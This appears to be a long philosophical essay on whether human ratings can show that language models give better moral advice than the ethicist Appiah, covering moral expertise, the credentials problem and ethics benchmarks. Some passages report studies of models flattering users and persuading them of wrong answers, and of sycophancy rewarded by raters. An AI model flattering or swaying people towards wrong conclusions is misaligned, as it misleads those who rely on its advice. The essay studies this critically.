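A preference for approval is a more serious problem for preference ratings than a bias towards long answers, because length is at worst irrelevant to moral quality, while approval changes what people are told about their own conduct. Some of the participants were presumably in the right, and for them an approving answer was correct. But if people prefer approval whether or not they deserve it, nobody can use their preference to tell whether they did.

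The effect may be weaker in the blind comparisons because those raters were judging advice to somebody else, and had little reason to mind if a reply scolded the man with the trust fund. GPT-4's reply did criticise his silence, though it sympathised with him first and reassured him afterwards. Terwiesch and Meincke could not ask the letter writers to judge the replies. The research on sycophancy suggests that the letter writers might have been worse judges than strangers, at least when the right advice was unwelcome.

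### Ratings where the answers are known

The evidence so far concerns whether ratings change when they should not. It is easier to study whether ratings fall when advice gets worse in medicine, where doctors can check the advice. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, showed 300 people answers to medical questions, some written by doctors on an online health service and others by a language model. Physicians had graded the model's answers as high or low in accuracy. Participants found the model's low-accuracy answers about as valid, trustworthy and satisfactory as the doctors' answers, and many said they would follow the low-accuracy advice.

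Lay readers must have been using something other than accuracy, perhaps how well the advice fit their expectations. In the experiment reported in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, participants found the same kind of advice more credible when it supposedly came from a licensed nurse than from an AI. Whether the advice was intuitive mattered more than its source, particularly when the health risk was high. Evidence sometimes supports a medical treatment that sounds wrong, and readers who go by intuition will rate that advice lower. If readers judge moral advice the same way, they will rate a model that reproduces common opinion highly whether or not that opinion is right.

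In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied whether people notice over time that an adviser is unreliable. Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two options, one of them correct. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. In the first four conversations, the model argued either always for the correct answer (the helpful adviser) or always for the wrong one (the unhelpful adviser). The researchers used the fifth conversation to measure how far participants still relied on the adviser.

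When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted helpful advisers 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21%. When they never learned it, the unhelpful adviser persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Four conversations with an adviser that was wrong every time did not detectably change its influence. Of the tactics advisers used, flattery was most closely linked to success.

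This experiment is a poor guide to moral advice in general for two reasons. Jones and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions, and students in a preliminary test got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing. Many moral questions are easier, such as whether an armed robbery is wrong. True claims also had an advantage over false ones when participants were very confident of their answer, so an adviser that told the man with the trust fund to forge payslips would probably meet resistance. An adviser that made a subtler mistake might not, and people tend to seek advice on questions where they are less confident.

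The second feature is the feedback participants received. They could learn to distrust a bad adviser only because somebody told them the answers, and people who follow moral advice are seldom corrected this way. In this respect, the experiment probably applies better to ethics than to physics, where someone who doubts an adviser can look up the answer.

These experiments weaken the presumption that readers would notice bad advice, but none of them shows that raters of moral advice are mistaken. Jones and colleagues could make an adviser wrong every time because they knew the answers, and nobody can do that for the contested questions in Appiah's column. The presumption is somewhat stronger in ethics than in medicine, because a letter to The Ethicist contains most of the relevant facts, while a lay reader of a medical answer may lack the facts needed to judge it.

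Researchers could test how much readers use those facts without settling any moral dispute. They could take a good reply to the letter about the trust fund and write a second version that misstates a fact from the letter, for instance by saying the man had never lied about his work. The second version would be worse advice under every moral theory, since it answers a different case. If lay raters scored the two versions alike, their scores for subtler qualities would deserve little confidence.

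### Influence with and without reasons

Liking advice and following it are different reactions, and two experiments by the same three researchers suggest that reasons affect one more than the other. For *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT several times, in different words, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. This was in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against. They then showed each participant one of these answers before asking about a trolley dilemma.

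The advice that participants happened to see had a large effect on their judgments. In the version where someone must push a stranger off a bridge, it changed the majority verdict. Telling participants that the adviser was a chatbot made little difference. Although 80% said that they would have made the same judgment without the advice, participants' own accounts of what they would have judged still differed according to the advice they had read. They were somewhat readier to suspect influence on others, since only 67% thought that other participants would have judged the same way without advice.

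The analysis includes only the 41% of participants who could later name both the adviser and its recommendation. These people had taken in the advice, so the effect on everyone who saw it may have been smaller. The experiment also had no group without advice, so it can measure the difference between the two recommendations' effects but not the size of each.

In the follow-up experiment, reported in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) tested whether ChatGPT's arguments explained its influence. They used the bridge dilemma again and cut the argument from half of the answers, leaving only the recommendation. The table shows the percentage of participants who thought it right to push the stranger.

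| Named adviser | Argument included | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% |
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |

Participants found the advice less plausible without an argument, but removing the argument did not reduce the advice's influence, whether it was labeled as coming from ChatGPT or from a moral advisor. On a scale from 0 to 6, they rated the plausibility of ChatGPT's advice at 3.95 with an argument and 3.29 without one, and the drop was about the same for the moral advisor.

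This result mildly supports the validity of ratings, because readers rated advice higher when it gave reasons. It does not show that they can tell good reasons from bad ones, since the experiment only compared advice that included an argument with advice that did not. Ratings are also a poor guide to influence, because a bare instruction can score lower and still move people just as much. Similarly, Landes and colleagues found that participants trusted an AI adviser less than a philosopher but were equally swayed by both.

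Krügel and colleagues attribute their 2025 result to the discomfort of the dilemma. They argue that people who have to choose between two bad options welcome any way out and justify it afterwards. As evidence, they note that participants who followed the advice found it more plausible when it came from ChatGPT than when the same words came from a moral advisor. They think these participants knew ChatGPT had little moral authority and made up for it by overrating its argument.

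That explanation may be right, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers argue that random assignment should have made the groups alike, and so they reject the alternative that people followed ChatGPT because they found its advice plausible. But they compared only the people who followed the advice, and random assignment doesn't make those smaller groups alike. If people need more convincing before they follow a chatbot, those who do will be the ones who found its advice most plausible. The bridge dilemma is also remote from ordinary life, and reasons may matter more when someone is deciding what to tell a spouse.

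### Style as part of good advice

Defenders of the ratings can reasonably object to treating style as contamination, because style is part of what makes advice good. Even a perfectly reasoned reply is bad advice if the man with the trust fund can't follow it, or if it insults him so much that he stops reading. Clarity and tact help him see what he owes his spouse and make him more likely to act on it, so raters who reward them are rewarding part of what advice is meant to do.

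The strength of this objection depends on what the researchers asked. Terwiesch and Meincke asked which reply was more useful, and a clearer reply is more useful, so a preference for clarity does not undermine their measure. Aharoni and colleagues asked which author was more virtuous, and Dillion and colleagues asked whether advice was correct. Elegant phrasing is weak evidence of virtue and does not make advice correct, so a preference for it can introduce error into those ratings. Flattery is harder to defend even as part of usefulness, because it can make readers feel better while leaving them less able to see what they have done.

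Aharoni and colleagues accept that style and content "could be conceptually hard to separate", because readers use word choice to work out what a writer means. They suggest matching the length of answers more closely, or replacing the words with illustrations. But illustrations would lose most of the reasons, because concepts such as a right to personal autonomy are hard to draw. Researchers outside ethics have tried to measure style and content separately. *Style Content Success of Ideas* uses a class of language features to distinguish how people present an idea from the idea itself, and suggests that presentation contributes to an idea's success beyond its content.

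An experiment could separate style from content more directly by exchanging the styles. An editor would rewrite Appiah's replies in GPT-4's usual style and GPT-4's in Appiah's, and raters would compare all four versions without knowing who wrote them. Style would explain the preference if raters favoured GPT-4's style regardless of whose reasoning was in it, and content would explain it if they favoured GPT-4's reasoning in either style. The Wharton team had two of the four versions, Appiah's own replies and GPT-4's in his style.

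The editor would face the difficulty that Aharoni and colleagues describe. GPT-4's reply about the trust fund includes a sentence suggesting that the man may have wanted to be loved for himself and not for his money. The sentence is tactful, and an editor who wanted a brisker tone might cut it. But it also gives a possible motive for his silence, which affects how much he is to blame.

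## Moral expertise and the problem of recognising it

*Experts* (Goldman 2001) separates real experts from "reputational" experts, whom many people believe to be experts, rightly or wrongly. A rating of perceived moral expertise measures reputation. It is also evidence of real moral expertise if raters can recognise an expert from what they read, but philosophers since Plato have doubted that people can do this. Goldman notes that in one of Plato's dialogues, Socrates wonders whether people can tell a real doctor from someone who pretends to be one. Moral advisers are harder to assess than doctors, who can be judged by whether their patients recover, because it is not obvious what a moral adviser would have to be good at.

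### What a moral expert would be good at

In a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, reported in *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a large majority said that moral expertise exists, but they disagreed about what it consists in.

The simplest definition of moral expertise is reliability. Lohmar (2021), in *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*, asks whether some people are significantly more reliable than the average person on questions such as whether an act is permissible. He adds that beating the average may not be enough, because if most people did much worse than chance, someone who did only slightly worse than chance would easily beat them and still not be an expert. Goldman also expects an expert to answer new questions correctly, which matters for a model whose training data may include the answers to old ones. Reliability is a rate, so it can't be measured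 from a single reply. It could be measured from the 50 replies in the GPT-4o experiment, but only if someone knew which of them were correct.

Another definition requires the expert to justify the advice. In *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, Cholbi (2018) argues that people consult a moral expert when their own intuitions conflict or provide no answer, so the expert has to explain which principles apply and why. He concludes that the expert must know the correct moral theory. A written reply is better evidence of justification than of anything else, because it states the reasons. If Cholbi is right, though, a reader who doesn't know which theory is correct can see that a reply gives reasons but can't tell whether they are the right ones.

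Moral understanding means grasping for oneself the reasons why something is right or wrong. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Moral Testimony* (2014) illustrates this with someone who believes that it is raining because a colleague said so, which is a perfectly good explanation. If she gives the same explanation for believing that eating meat is wrong, people expect her to add reasons. An author can write down good reasons without grasping them, as students do when they copy from a textbook. The natural test is to change the case. Someone who understands why the man with the trust fund should confess could say what difference it would make if his spouse had once asked never to hear about his family's money. The comparisons with Appiah used single replies and no follow-up questions.

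Finally, a moral expert might be someone who lives well. Cholbi reports that the philosopher Julia Driver separates people who judge well from people who act well and from people with insight into the nature of morality. Cholbi compares them to a fluent speaker, a poet and a grammarian, who are all experts in a language but may not share each other's skills. Readers can't tell from a reply how its author lives, but this may not matter much for advice. In *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of their bioethics podcast, Pierson and Gibert told McGrath, a philosopher at Princeton, that professional ethicists are more likely than other people to think everyone should give to charity, yet don't give more themselves. This reminded her of doctors who smoke outside the hospital, whose medical knowledge nobody doubts. The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, though, because people have other grounds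 for thinking that doctors know medicine.

### Singer's case for philosophers

In the mid-twentieth century, several leading British philosophers denied that their subject gave them any authority on how to live. A. J. Ayer called it "silly, as well as presumptuous" for a philosopher to pose as a champion of virtue. C. D. Broad wrote that moral philosophers have no special information about right and wrong. Singer (1972) replied in *Moral Experts* that hard moral questions take work, and that some people are better placed to do it.

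Gilbert Ryle argued that knowing right from wrong is a matter of caring about it, so an honest person isn't an expert in anything. Singer grants that caring is essential, but it doesn't settle what to do when honesty and charity conflict. In one of his examples, a wealthy man overpays you by mistake, and you could either tell him or give the money to famine relief.

Singer's other example is someone who wonders whether to eat meat. They need facts about how much animals can suffer, how farms treat them, and how a vegetarian diet affects health and the food supply. They also have to decide which facts are relevant, combine them with a moral view, and watch for bias from liking meat. Singer concludes that people who know moral concepts and arguments, and have time to think, will reach soundly based conclusions more often than people who lack both. This claim is about averages, so it doesn't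 make any philosopher the final authority on a particular question.

More than 40 years later, Singer (2015), in *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism*, decided that he had read Broad too hastily. Broad went on to say that philosophers should clear up confusions in people's moral beliefs and check whether those beliefs are consistent. Much of Singer's own work does this. Most people think it would be seriously wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to save an expensive pair of shoes, but they don't condemn someone who fails to save a distant child's life at a similar cost. Noticing such a conflict takes skill, but it doesn't determine which belief to give up. Singer accepts that someone could avoid his conclusion by saying that it is fine to let the child drown.

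McGrath thinks the qualifications Singer lists are not enough for moral expertise. A later version of his list has five: logic, a grasp of moral concepts, knowledge of ethical theories, relevant facts and time to reflect. McGrath objects that an undergraduate who paid attention in an introductory course would meet them, and that professors who meet them far better still disagree with each other. Disagreement limits how reliable philosophers can be as a group. If they divide 60 to 40 on a yes-or-no question, at most 60% of them are right.

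Lohmar defends the philosophers by comparing a person's judgment before and after careful deliberation. Someone who faces a hard decision may spend weeks gathering facts, looking for bias and talking to friends, which would be pointless if it didn't tend to improve their judgment. Moral philosophers do the same for a living, with better training and harsher critics. I find no real conflict between this and McGrath's point, because philosophers could be well above average across all moral questions and still barely better than chance on the ones that divide them most.

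In *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*, Archard (2011) denies that philosophers are moral experts, but he doesn't think their disagreements prove that they aren't.

Language models seem to have several of the advantages Singer described. Thilo Hagendorff, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, told Scientific American that people can learn from only a limited number of books and social experiences, while a language model "basically knows the Internet". He concluded that models reason about morality far better than the average human. McGrath's objection applies here too, because a model could have the materials for good judgment and still judge badly. Singer's tasks also include removing bias, and Dillion and her colleagues cited earlier findings of prejudice in models' answers.

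### The credentials problem

In 2007 Cholbi argued that even if moral experts exist, the people who need one can't find one. His argument, known as the credentials problem, runs roughly as follows:

1. Moral experts don't need anyone else's moral expertise.
2. Non-experts can't tell whether advice about a complex moral situation is correct.
3. To identify a moral expert, a person has to be able to tell whether the expert's advice is correct.
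4. Therefore, the people who need a moral expert can't identify one.

Cholbi ties moral expertise to advice because he thinks a moral expert has a function. He wrote that just as nothing counts as a chair if people can't reliably sit on it, nobody counts as a moral expert without meeting the expectations of people who want reliable moral advice.

Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, rejects the claim that experts need no expert, since they often need help from others in their own field. Cholbi's later paper contains an answer. A lawyer may be unwise to represent herself because she is too close to the case, but Cholbi would say that when she hires another lawyer, she is in effect a non-expert consulting an expert. This preserves the claim, but it makes whether someone is an expert depend on the circumstances.

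A bigger weakness is that the argument sorts everyone into experts and non-experts, when most people fall in between. Nguyen thinks that someone with a moderately reliable moral sense may well pick a good adviser. A member of the Ku Klux Klan will probably pick a bad one, whose advice will make his views worse, and he will then choose his next adviser with even poorer judgment. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and it can trap people who are neither lazy nor dishonest. On his account, moral advice is useful to many people but is least likely to help those with the worst judgment.

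The word "complex" also limits the argument. Cholbi thinks nearly everyone knows there is something wrong with deceiving people, harming them or breaking promises to them. Lay readers can therefore reject an adviser who tells the man with the trust fund to forge payslips. They face the credentials problem when both advisers avoid such obvious mistakes, as Appiah and GPT-4o usually do.

### A lay rater's choice between Appiah and GPT-4o

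Suppose a lay rater has to say whether Appiah or GPT-4o gave the more correct advice on a letter about a hard moral question. If both recommend the same course, the rater can compare only their reasons and style. If they recommend opposite courses, the rater will tend to favour the one they agree with, so the choice will be about as reliable as the rater's own opinion of the case.

Using many raters helps only under certain conditions, which the Marquis de Condorcet worked out in the eighteenth century. Suppose that 901 people answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 55% chance of being right. The majority will be right more than 99% of the time. If each has a 45% chance, the majority will be wrong more than 99% of the time. A large sample therefore makes a slight tendency nearly decisive, but the researcher has to know whether raters tend to be right or wrong on hard moral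 questions. Raters from one country and one decade also share many blind spots, so their errors are not independent.

Marcus objected to the experiments with Appiah, telling Scientific American that it is "wrongheaded" to assume that the average judgment of crowd workers "casually evaluating a situation" is more reliable than Appiah's. Researchers can report which advice people prefer without assuming this. But anyone who infers from the ratings that GPT-4o's advice was more correct is trusting the raters' judgment over Appiah's wherever his advice conflicts with GPT-4o's.

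Marcus also faces the credentials problem, since he needs some reason to rank Appiah above the crowd. His reason is that Appiah thinks long and hard about his answers, and anyone who sleeps on a difficult decision accepts that this usually helps. It is less clear what Marcus thinks Appiah is more reliable at, because he also says that ethical dilemmas typically have no straightforward right and wrong answers. He could reply that some answers are still better than others, and that careful thought helps people find them.

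### The missing independent check

McGrath also argues that moral experts are hard to identify because ethics lacks an "independent check, one not itself subject to significant controversy" (quoted in Sherman, 2014, *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*). Weather forecasting has such a check, since people who know nothing about meteorology can compare two forecasting apps by going outside to see whether it is raining. They can likewise judge a cobbler by wearing the shoes.

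McGrath contrasts this with the choice between Singer, a utilitarian who judges acts by their consequences, and Christine Korsgaard, who follows Kant. The two reach different conclusions, and nobody can check by observation who is right. People have to choose between them using the same moral judgment they hoped an expert would improve.

Outsiders can also check expertise indirectly. Nguyen points out that he can't assess particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on it and their reactors work. He suspects that morality can't be checked this way, because no other field seems to depend on its results. Andow (2015), in *Expecting moral philosophers to be reliable*, argues that philosophers do get enough feedback on their intuitions. But if that feedback comes from other philosophers, outsiders can't use it unless they already trust philosophers.

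*Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (McGrath, 2011) considers what doubt about moral experts means for moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks of them. If realism is right, some people should be better than others at discovering moral truths, and taking their word should be no stranger than taking a geographer's. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* gives the example of someone who learns from a friend that Tartu is in Estonia, which seems normal. But McGrath describes a man who sees nothing wrong with eating meat and yet gives it up, explaining only that his wife told him it was immoral. A realist has to explain why this seems odd.

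The missing check is one explanation, since there may be moral experts whom nobody can identify. McGrath believes that moral questions have correct answers and regards the difficulty as practical. She told Pierson and Gibert that experts might become easy to identify if moral theorists had a breakthrough and all came to agree. The explanation in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* is that people see each other as moral equals, and that it is odd to rely on an equal for something you can judge just as well yourself. If so, lay raters are closer to being Appiah's peers than Marcus supposes, and their disagreement with him counts for more.

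### Following people who took the advice

The philosopher Riaz argued in 2021 that ethics has an independent check in the lives of people who take moral advice. If someone acts on an adviser's recommendation and their life gets noticeably better or worse while nothing else important changes, neighbours who know them can often tell whether the advice was right. If a high proportion of an adviser's recommendations turn out well, the best explanation may be that the adviser has moral knowledge. The neighbours use some moral judgment of their own, but Riaz thinks it is too elementary to make the adviser unnecessary.

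To build a rating study on this idea, researchers could recruit people with real dilemmas, randomly assign each one to receive advice from an ethicist or a language model, and interview them a year later. Random assignment would remove the need for Riaz's condition that nothing else changed, because other changes would on average affect both groups equally. If 60% of one group and 55% of the other said that things had turned out well, the study would need about 1,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Appiah would take 29 years to write that many replies at one letter a week, but several ethicists could share the work, and the results would then not depend on one man.

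Such a study would still assume that good outcomes are a sign of correct advice. Right advice can end badly, which Riaz allows for by judging advisers on many cases. But an adviser who consistently favoured the person asking, at other people's expense, would also build an excellent record. To detect this, the researchers would need to interview spouses, colleagues and anyone else affected. For some questions they could not interview those with the most at stake, such as the animals when the question is whether to eat meat.

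They would also have to decide which outcomes count. Measuring everyone's satisfaction would favour advisers who aim at satisfaction over those who think some duties hold even when they make people unhappy. Complaints are also an imperfect guide. McGrath suggests that unrest is evidence of an unjust society, but Riaz cites Peter Railton's observation that long-suffering groups often act only when they lose something they are used to having. People may put up with an injustice for generations, and a one-year follow-up would miss it.

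McGrath proposes another kind of track record. If you and I have often disagreed about moral questions, and I have usually come to agree with you after further thought, I have some reason to trust you the next time we disagree. A study could use this by collecting verdicts from Appiah and a model on 50 dilemmas and keeping them sealed. Participants would give their own verdicts, spend some weeks learning the facts and discussing the cases, and then answer again. The researchers would count how often participants had moved towards Appiah's verdicts and how often towards the model's.

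Krügel and colleagues found that ChatGPT's recommendation could change people's verdicts even without an argument, so an adviser whose verdicts were public could build a good record simply by being persuasive. Sealing the adviser's verdicts guards against this, but the study would still assume that reflection and discussion bring people closer to the truth. Opinions can also change in other ways. McGrath thinks American attitudes to same-sex couples improved quickly in the 1990s because well-loved public figures came out as gay, and admiration for the wrong people could just as easily make opinions worse.

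### Signs that an adviser deserves trust

Goldman looks for evidence that a novice can use without judging the expert's conclusions. He compares the novice to a juror who did not see the crime but can find out whether a witness was at the scene and has good eyesight. Similarly, a novice can look at how well experts answer their rivals, whether other experts agree with them, what qualifications they have, whether they have a stake in the answer, and how often they have been right before.

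Nguyen reports that Goldman finds track records the most promising of these signs, but judging a track record in ethics requires a way to check whether past advice was right, and that is what's missing. Agreement among experts helps only someone who already knows who the experts are. Skill in debate is a risky sign because a good debater can have an answer to everything and still be wrong. Terwiesch made a similar point about language models to Scientific American, saying that a persuasive adviser can also persuade people that its ethical advice is good.

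Bias is a more useful guide to whose moral judgment to doubt. Sherman notes that McGrath came to accept that nineteenth-century abolitionists had good reason to trust their own judgment over their opponents', since many of those opponents had money in the slave trade. The abolitionists could see that this made their opponents' judgment suspect without first proving themselves moral experts. McGrath doubts that any current controversy is so clear, but the same reasoning applies to advisers. Appiah gains little from what the man with the trust fund decides. A company that sells access to a language model gains if people enjoy the model's replies, which is a reason to look out for flattery.

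Blind ratings hide an adviser's qualifications, interests and record. That leaves raters with little except the quality of the writing and the argument, which Goldman thinks novices are poorly equipped to judge.

A study could restore one of his signs without revealing who wrote the advice, by testing how advisers respond to objections. Researchers would send both advisers the same sound and unsound objections and show raters the exchanges. For GPT-4's reply about the trust fund, a sound objection would be that it ignores the invented consultancy, and an unsound one would be that the man did nothing wrong because his family told him to keep quiet. A good adviser would accept the first and reject the second, while a model that agrees with everything it is told would accept both.

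The researchers would have to sort the objections beforehand, which is easy when an objection points out a fact the adviser overlooked and harder when it makes a moral claim. They would also have to assume that advisers who handle objections well are more often right. That is plausible as a general rule, but Singer and Korsgaard both answer critics skilfully and still disagree.

### Recognising an argument one could not have written

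People who can't solve a chess problem can often see that a solution works once someone shows it to them. Driver suggests that moral experts can be identified in a similar way, by how convincing people find their explanations. If she is right, Cholbi is wrong to say that non-experts can't assess advice on hard cases. Singer's pond example supports Driver, since many readers who would never have thought of it see immediately that it challenges their beliefs. Singer also points out that philosophers don't grade students' essays by whether they agree with them, so trained readers, at least, can try to judge an argument separately from its conclusion.

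But a moral argument may fail because of something it leaves out, whereas a chess player can see every piece on the board. A rater who had forgotten about the consultancy would find nothing missing from GPT-4's reply about the trust fund. The experiment by Jones and colleagues is also discouraging, because participants who got no feedback did not learn to distrust an adviser that was always wrong. They heard only one side, though, and might have done better with two advisers arguing against each other.

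Researchers could test whether raters recognise good arguments or just conclusions they like. They would first ask raters for their verdict on a dilemma, then show them one logically valid argument and one fallacious argument for each side. Logicians can identify the fallacies without deciding the dilemma. Raters who can recognise good reasoning should score the valid argument against their own view above the fallacious argument for it.

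If most raters passed, their preference for GPT-4o's advice would be better evidence that it reasons well. It would still be weak evidence that the advice is correct, because a valid argument can start from a false premise. Someone could argue that hiding money from a spouse is always wrong, that the man hid money from his spouse, and that he therefore did wrong. The argument is valid, but the raters would still have to decide for themselves the moral question of whether hiding money from a spouse is always wrong.

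## Three meanings of the claim that ethics has no ground truth

People often say that ethics has no ground truth, or no known correct answers against which to check a judgment. For example, nobody can look up whether hiding money from a spouse is always wrong. The claim can mean three different things, and each causes a different problem for a study of moral advice.

The claim that ethics has no ground truth can mean that there are no moral facts. On this view, when the man with the trust fund asks whether he should reveal his secret, his question has no true answer. Raters who score a reply as highly correct are then not measuring correctness at all, and better raters would not help. Ratings of usefulness would still measure something, since advice can help the man get what he wants even if there are no moral facts.

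The claim can also mean that moral facts exist but nobody has reliable access to them. There is a fact about how many fish were in the Thames on the day Shakespeare died, but surveying 900 people would not help us learn it. If moral facts are like that, the man's question has an answer, but Appiah's opinion is no more reliable than a crowd worker's.

Finally, it can mean that some people have access to moral facts, but people disagree about which answers are right. This is a milder problem. Sayre-McCord (2013), in *Epistemology, Moral*, points out that people also disagree about evolution and the effects of vaccines, and that evidence could settle those disputes in principle. If moral disputes are similar, some people's ratings are evidence of which answers are right, but researchers can't produce an answer key that everyone accepts. Many people doubt that moral disputes are like this. If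 no evidence or argument could settle a dispute about abortion even in principle, it is hard to see how either side could know that it was right, which would mean that neither has access to the moral facts.

The three meanings are easy to confuse. Marcus's remark that ethical dilemmas typically have no straightforward right and wrong answers is consistent with all three, but his trust in Appiah's long reflection makes sense only if Appiah has some access to better answers.

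### The argument that ethics cannot be benchmarked

LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that nobody can build a benchmark for ethics. A benchmark is a set of test items together with a way of scoring the answers, such as the share of photographs that a program labels correctly. Blind ratings of advice aren't a benchmark in this sense, but anyone who uses them to measure correctness faces much the same argument:

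1. A benchmark compares a system's answers with correct ones, so it needs a ground truth.
2. An ethics benchmark has a ground truth only if moral facts exist and people have access to them.
3. Even experts dispute whether moral facts exist, so researchers can't take them for granted.
4. If moral facts don't exist, the benchmark measures something else, such as agreement with people's preferences or customs.
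5. If moral facts do exist, the benchmark still fails, because no set of examples can cover every situation a system might meet.

Step 3 alone supports only the charge that researchers have been careless. Researchers who rely on a disputed claim should defend it or at least admit that they are assuming it, but the claim may still be true. To show that an ethics benchmark is impossible, LaCroix and Luccioni need steps 4 and 5, which together cover the two possibilities.

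One objection to step 4 is that a program can learn to tell pictures of unicorns from pictures of zebras, although unicorns don't exist. In the published 2025 version of their paper, LaCroix and Luccioni reply that the pictures exist and that people agree on what counts as a unicorn. The moral counterpart of the pictures would be data about customs or preferences. Researchers could build a benchmark from such data, but they should then say that it measures customs or preferences. Terwiesch and Meincke met this demand by calling their measure perceived usefulness and reporting who the raters were. Dillion and colleagues did not meet it in their preprint, which credited models with human-level expertise in moral reasoning.

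Step 5 concerns the long tail, the many situations that are each too rare to appear in the data. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022) gives the example of Elaine Herzberg, whom a self-driving car struck and killed in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 while she was walking her bicycle in the street. The car's software apparently alternated between classifying her as a vehicle, a person and another object, and it made no allowance for jaywalkers.

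Every benchmark leaves out rare cases, including benchmarks for driving and medicine. A later failure doesn't change the fact that a system answered 90 of 100 test questions correctly. LaCroix and Luccioni point out that a chess program facing an unfamiliar position can only lose a game, while a system facing an unfamiliar moral situation may hurt someone. This risk is a good reason not to conclude from a score that a system is ethical, but it doesn't show that the score measures nothing. If moral facts exist and researchers know some of them, an ethics benchmark is possible, though limited.

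LaCroix and Luccioni have a stronger case against using dilemmas as test items. In the Moral Machine experiment, researchers used an online game to collect nearly 40 million data points on whom people around the world thought a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Edmond Awad, one of the researchers, said the purpose was to describe people's preferences, but he and some of his co-authors then proposed using the data to automate such decisions. LaCroix objects that this treats survey data as a proxy for moral facts.

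He and Luccioni also write that moral dilemmas "have no right answer, by design", which is too strong. A utilitarian thinks it right to push the stranger off the footbridge, a Kantian thinks it wrong, and each believes the other is mistaken. Philosophers use such dilemmas because theories and intuitions conflict over them. That conflict makes the dilemmas a poor basis for an answer key, but it shows only a lack of agreement, and one side could still be right.

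### Cases settled enough to score

Researchers could avoid this problem by testing models on cases that hardly anyone disputes. Sayre-McCord mentions that slavery is wrong and that killing innocent people for entertainment is wrong, and notes that any view denying that people know such things has a very serious drawback. Utilitarians and Kantians both condemn gratuitous cruelty, as do most philosophers who think that moral judgments merely express attitudes. A researcher can therefore mark an answer wrong if it approves of such cruelty, without first deciding what makes the cruelty wrong.

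Such tests can reveal real failures. Delphi, a system built at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, gives short moral verdicts on situations that users describe. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, report that Delphi called genocide wrong but "okay" if it creates jobs.

It can also be easier to rank two acts than to judge whether each is wrong. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) gives the example of killing one person or killing four. A utilitarian and a deontologist, who thinks some duties bind whatever the consequences, would probably agree that killing four is worse. But the utilitarian might accept killing one as the lesser evil, while the deontologist would call both wrong. This is encouraging for blind comparisons, in which raters only rank two replies. If one reply told the man with the trust fund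 to confess and the other told him to forge payslips, researchers could say which ranking was right without knowing whether he had a duty to confess.

The real comparisons involve harder questions than whether one may torture a cat. People write to Appiah when they have thought about a problem and still can't decide, often because considerations they accept conflict. The man with the trust fund knows that honesty matters, but he is asking whether to be honest now, after ten years of marriage and against his family's advice. Appiah and GPT-4 also usually avoid answers that everyone would reject, so a comparison between them depends mostly on the unsettled part of each letter.

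Parts of a hard letter may still be settled enough to score, such as whether a reply takes account of the invented consultancy. Philosophers have written rubrics that list such points, but a good score on these points doesn't show that the final recommendation is right.

People can also agree and be wrong. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) mentions the acceptance of slavery in the nineteenth-century United States and present-day prejudice against Roma people, a majority view in some parts of Europe. An answer key that slaveholders agreed on would have marked abolitionists wrong. The case against gratuitous cruelty has better support than agreement alone, because people who disagree about much else in ethics condemn it for different reasons.

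### What a rating would be evidence of

If raters prefer a model's advice to Appiah's, what their preference is evidence of depends partly on what moral claims are about. That is a question in metaethics, the study of the nature of morality.

Some realists think moral facts are natural facts, which people can discover by observation. One such view is that something is good if it produces pleasure, and another is that it is good if it satisfies someone's preferences. If either view is right, raters who favour advice to confess are in effect predicting how the man, the doctor and anyone else affected will fare, and their ratings are evidence to the extent that those predictions are accurate. A follow-up study like the one based on Riaz's idea could check the predictions.

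Even if satisfying preferences is what matters, a preference rating does not measure it directly. The advice will change the couple's lives, so their preferences count most, and the raters' liking for a reply adds almost nothing to the total. It is also hard to establish that satisfying preferences is what matters. As Sayre-McCord explains, the philosopher G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that people can always sensibly ask whether something that is pleasant or satisfies a preference is good, as they do about a sadist's pleasure.

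Other realists believe in moral facts that are not natural facts and that cause nothing, which is a bigger problem for ratings. A thermometer is evidence of temperature because heat affects the liquid inside it, but moral facts of this kind would not affect raters. Sayre-McCord describes the worry that upbringing, emotion, social norms and evolution fully explain people's moral beliefs. If so, raters would prefer the same reply whether the man ought to confess or keep quiet. The same would be true of Appiah, and the worry would remain even if everyone agreed.

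Defenders of moral facts that have no causal effects often compare them to mathematics. Numbers don't cause anything either, but people know by reasoning that two and two make four. If people know moral truths in a similar way, ratings based on careful reasoning are evidence of those truths, unlike ratings based on a reply's tone. However, moral philosophers have not reached the kind of agreement that mathematicians usually reach by checking one another's proofs.

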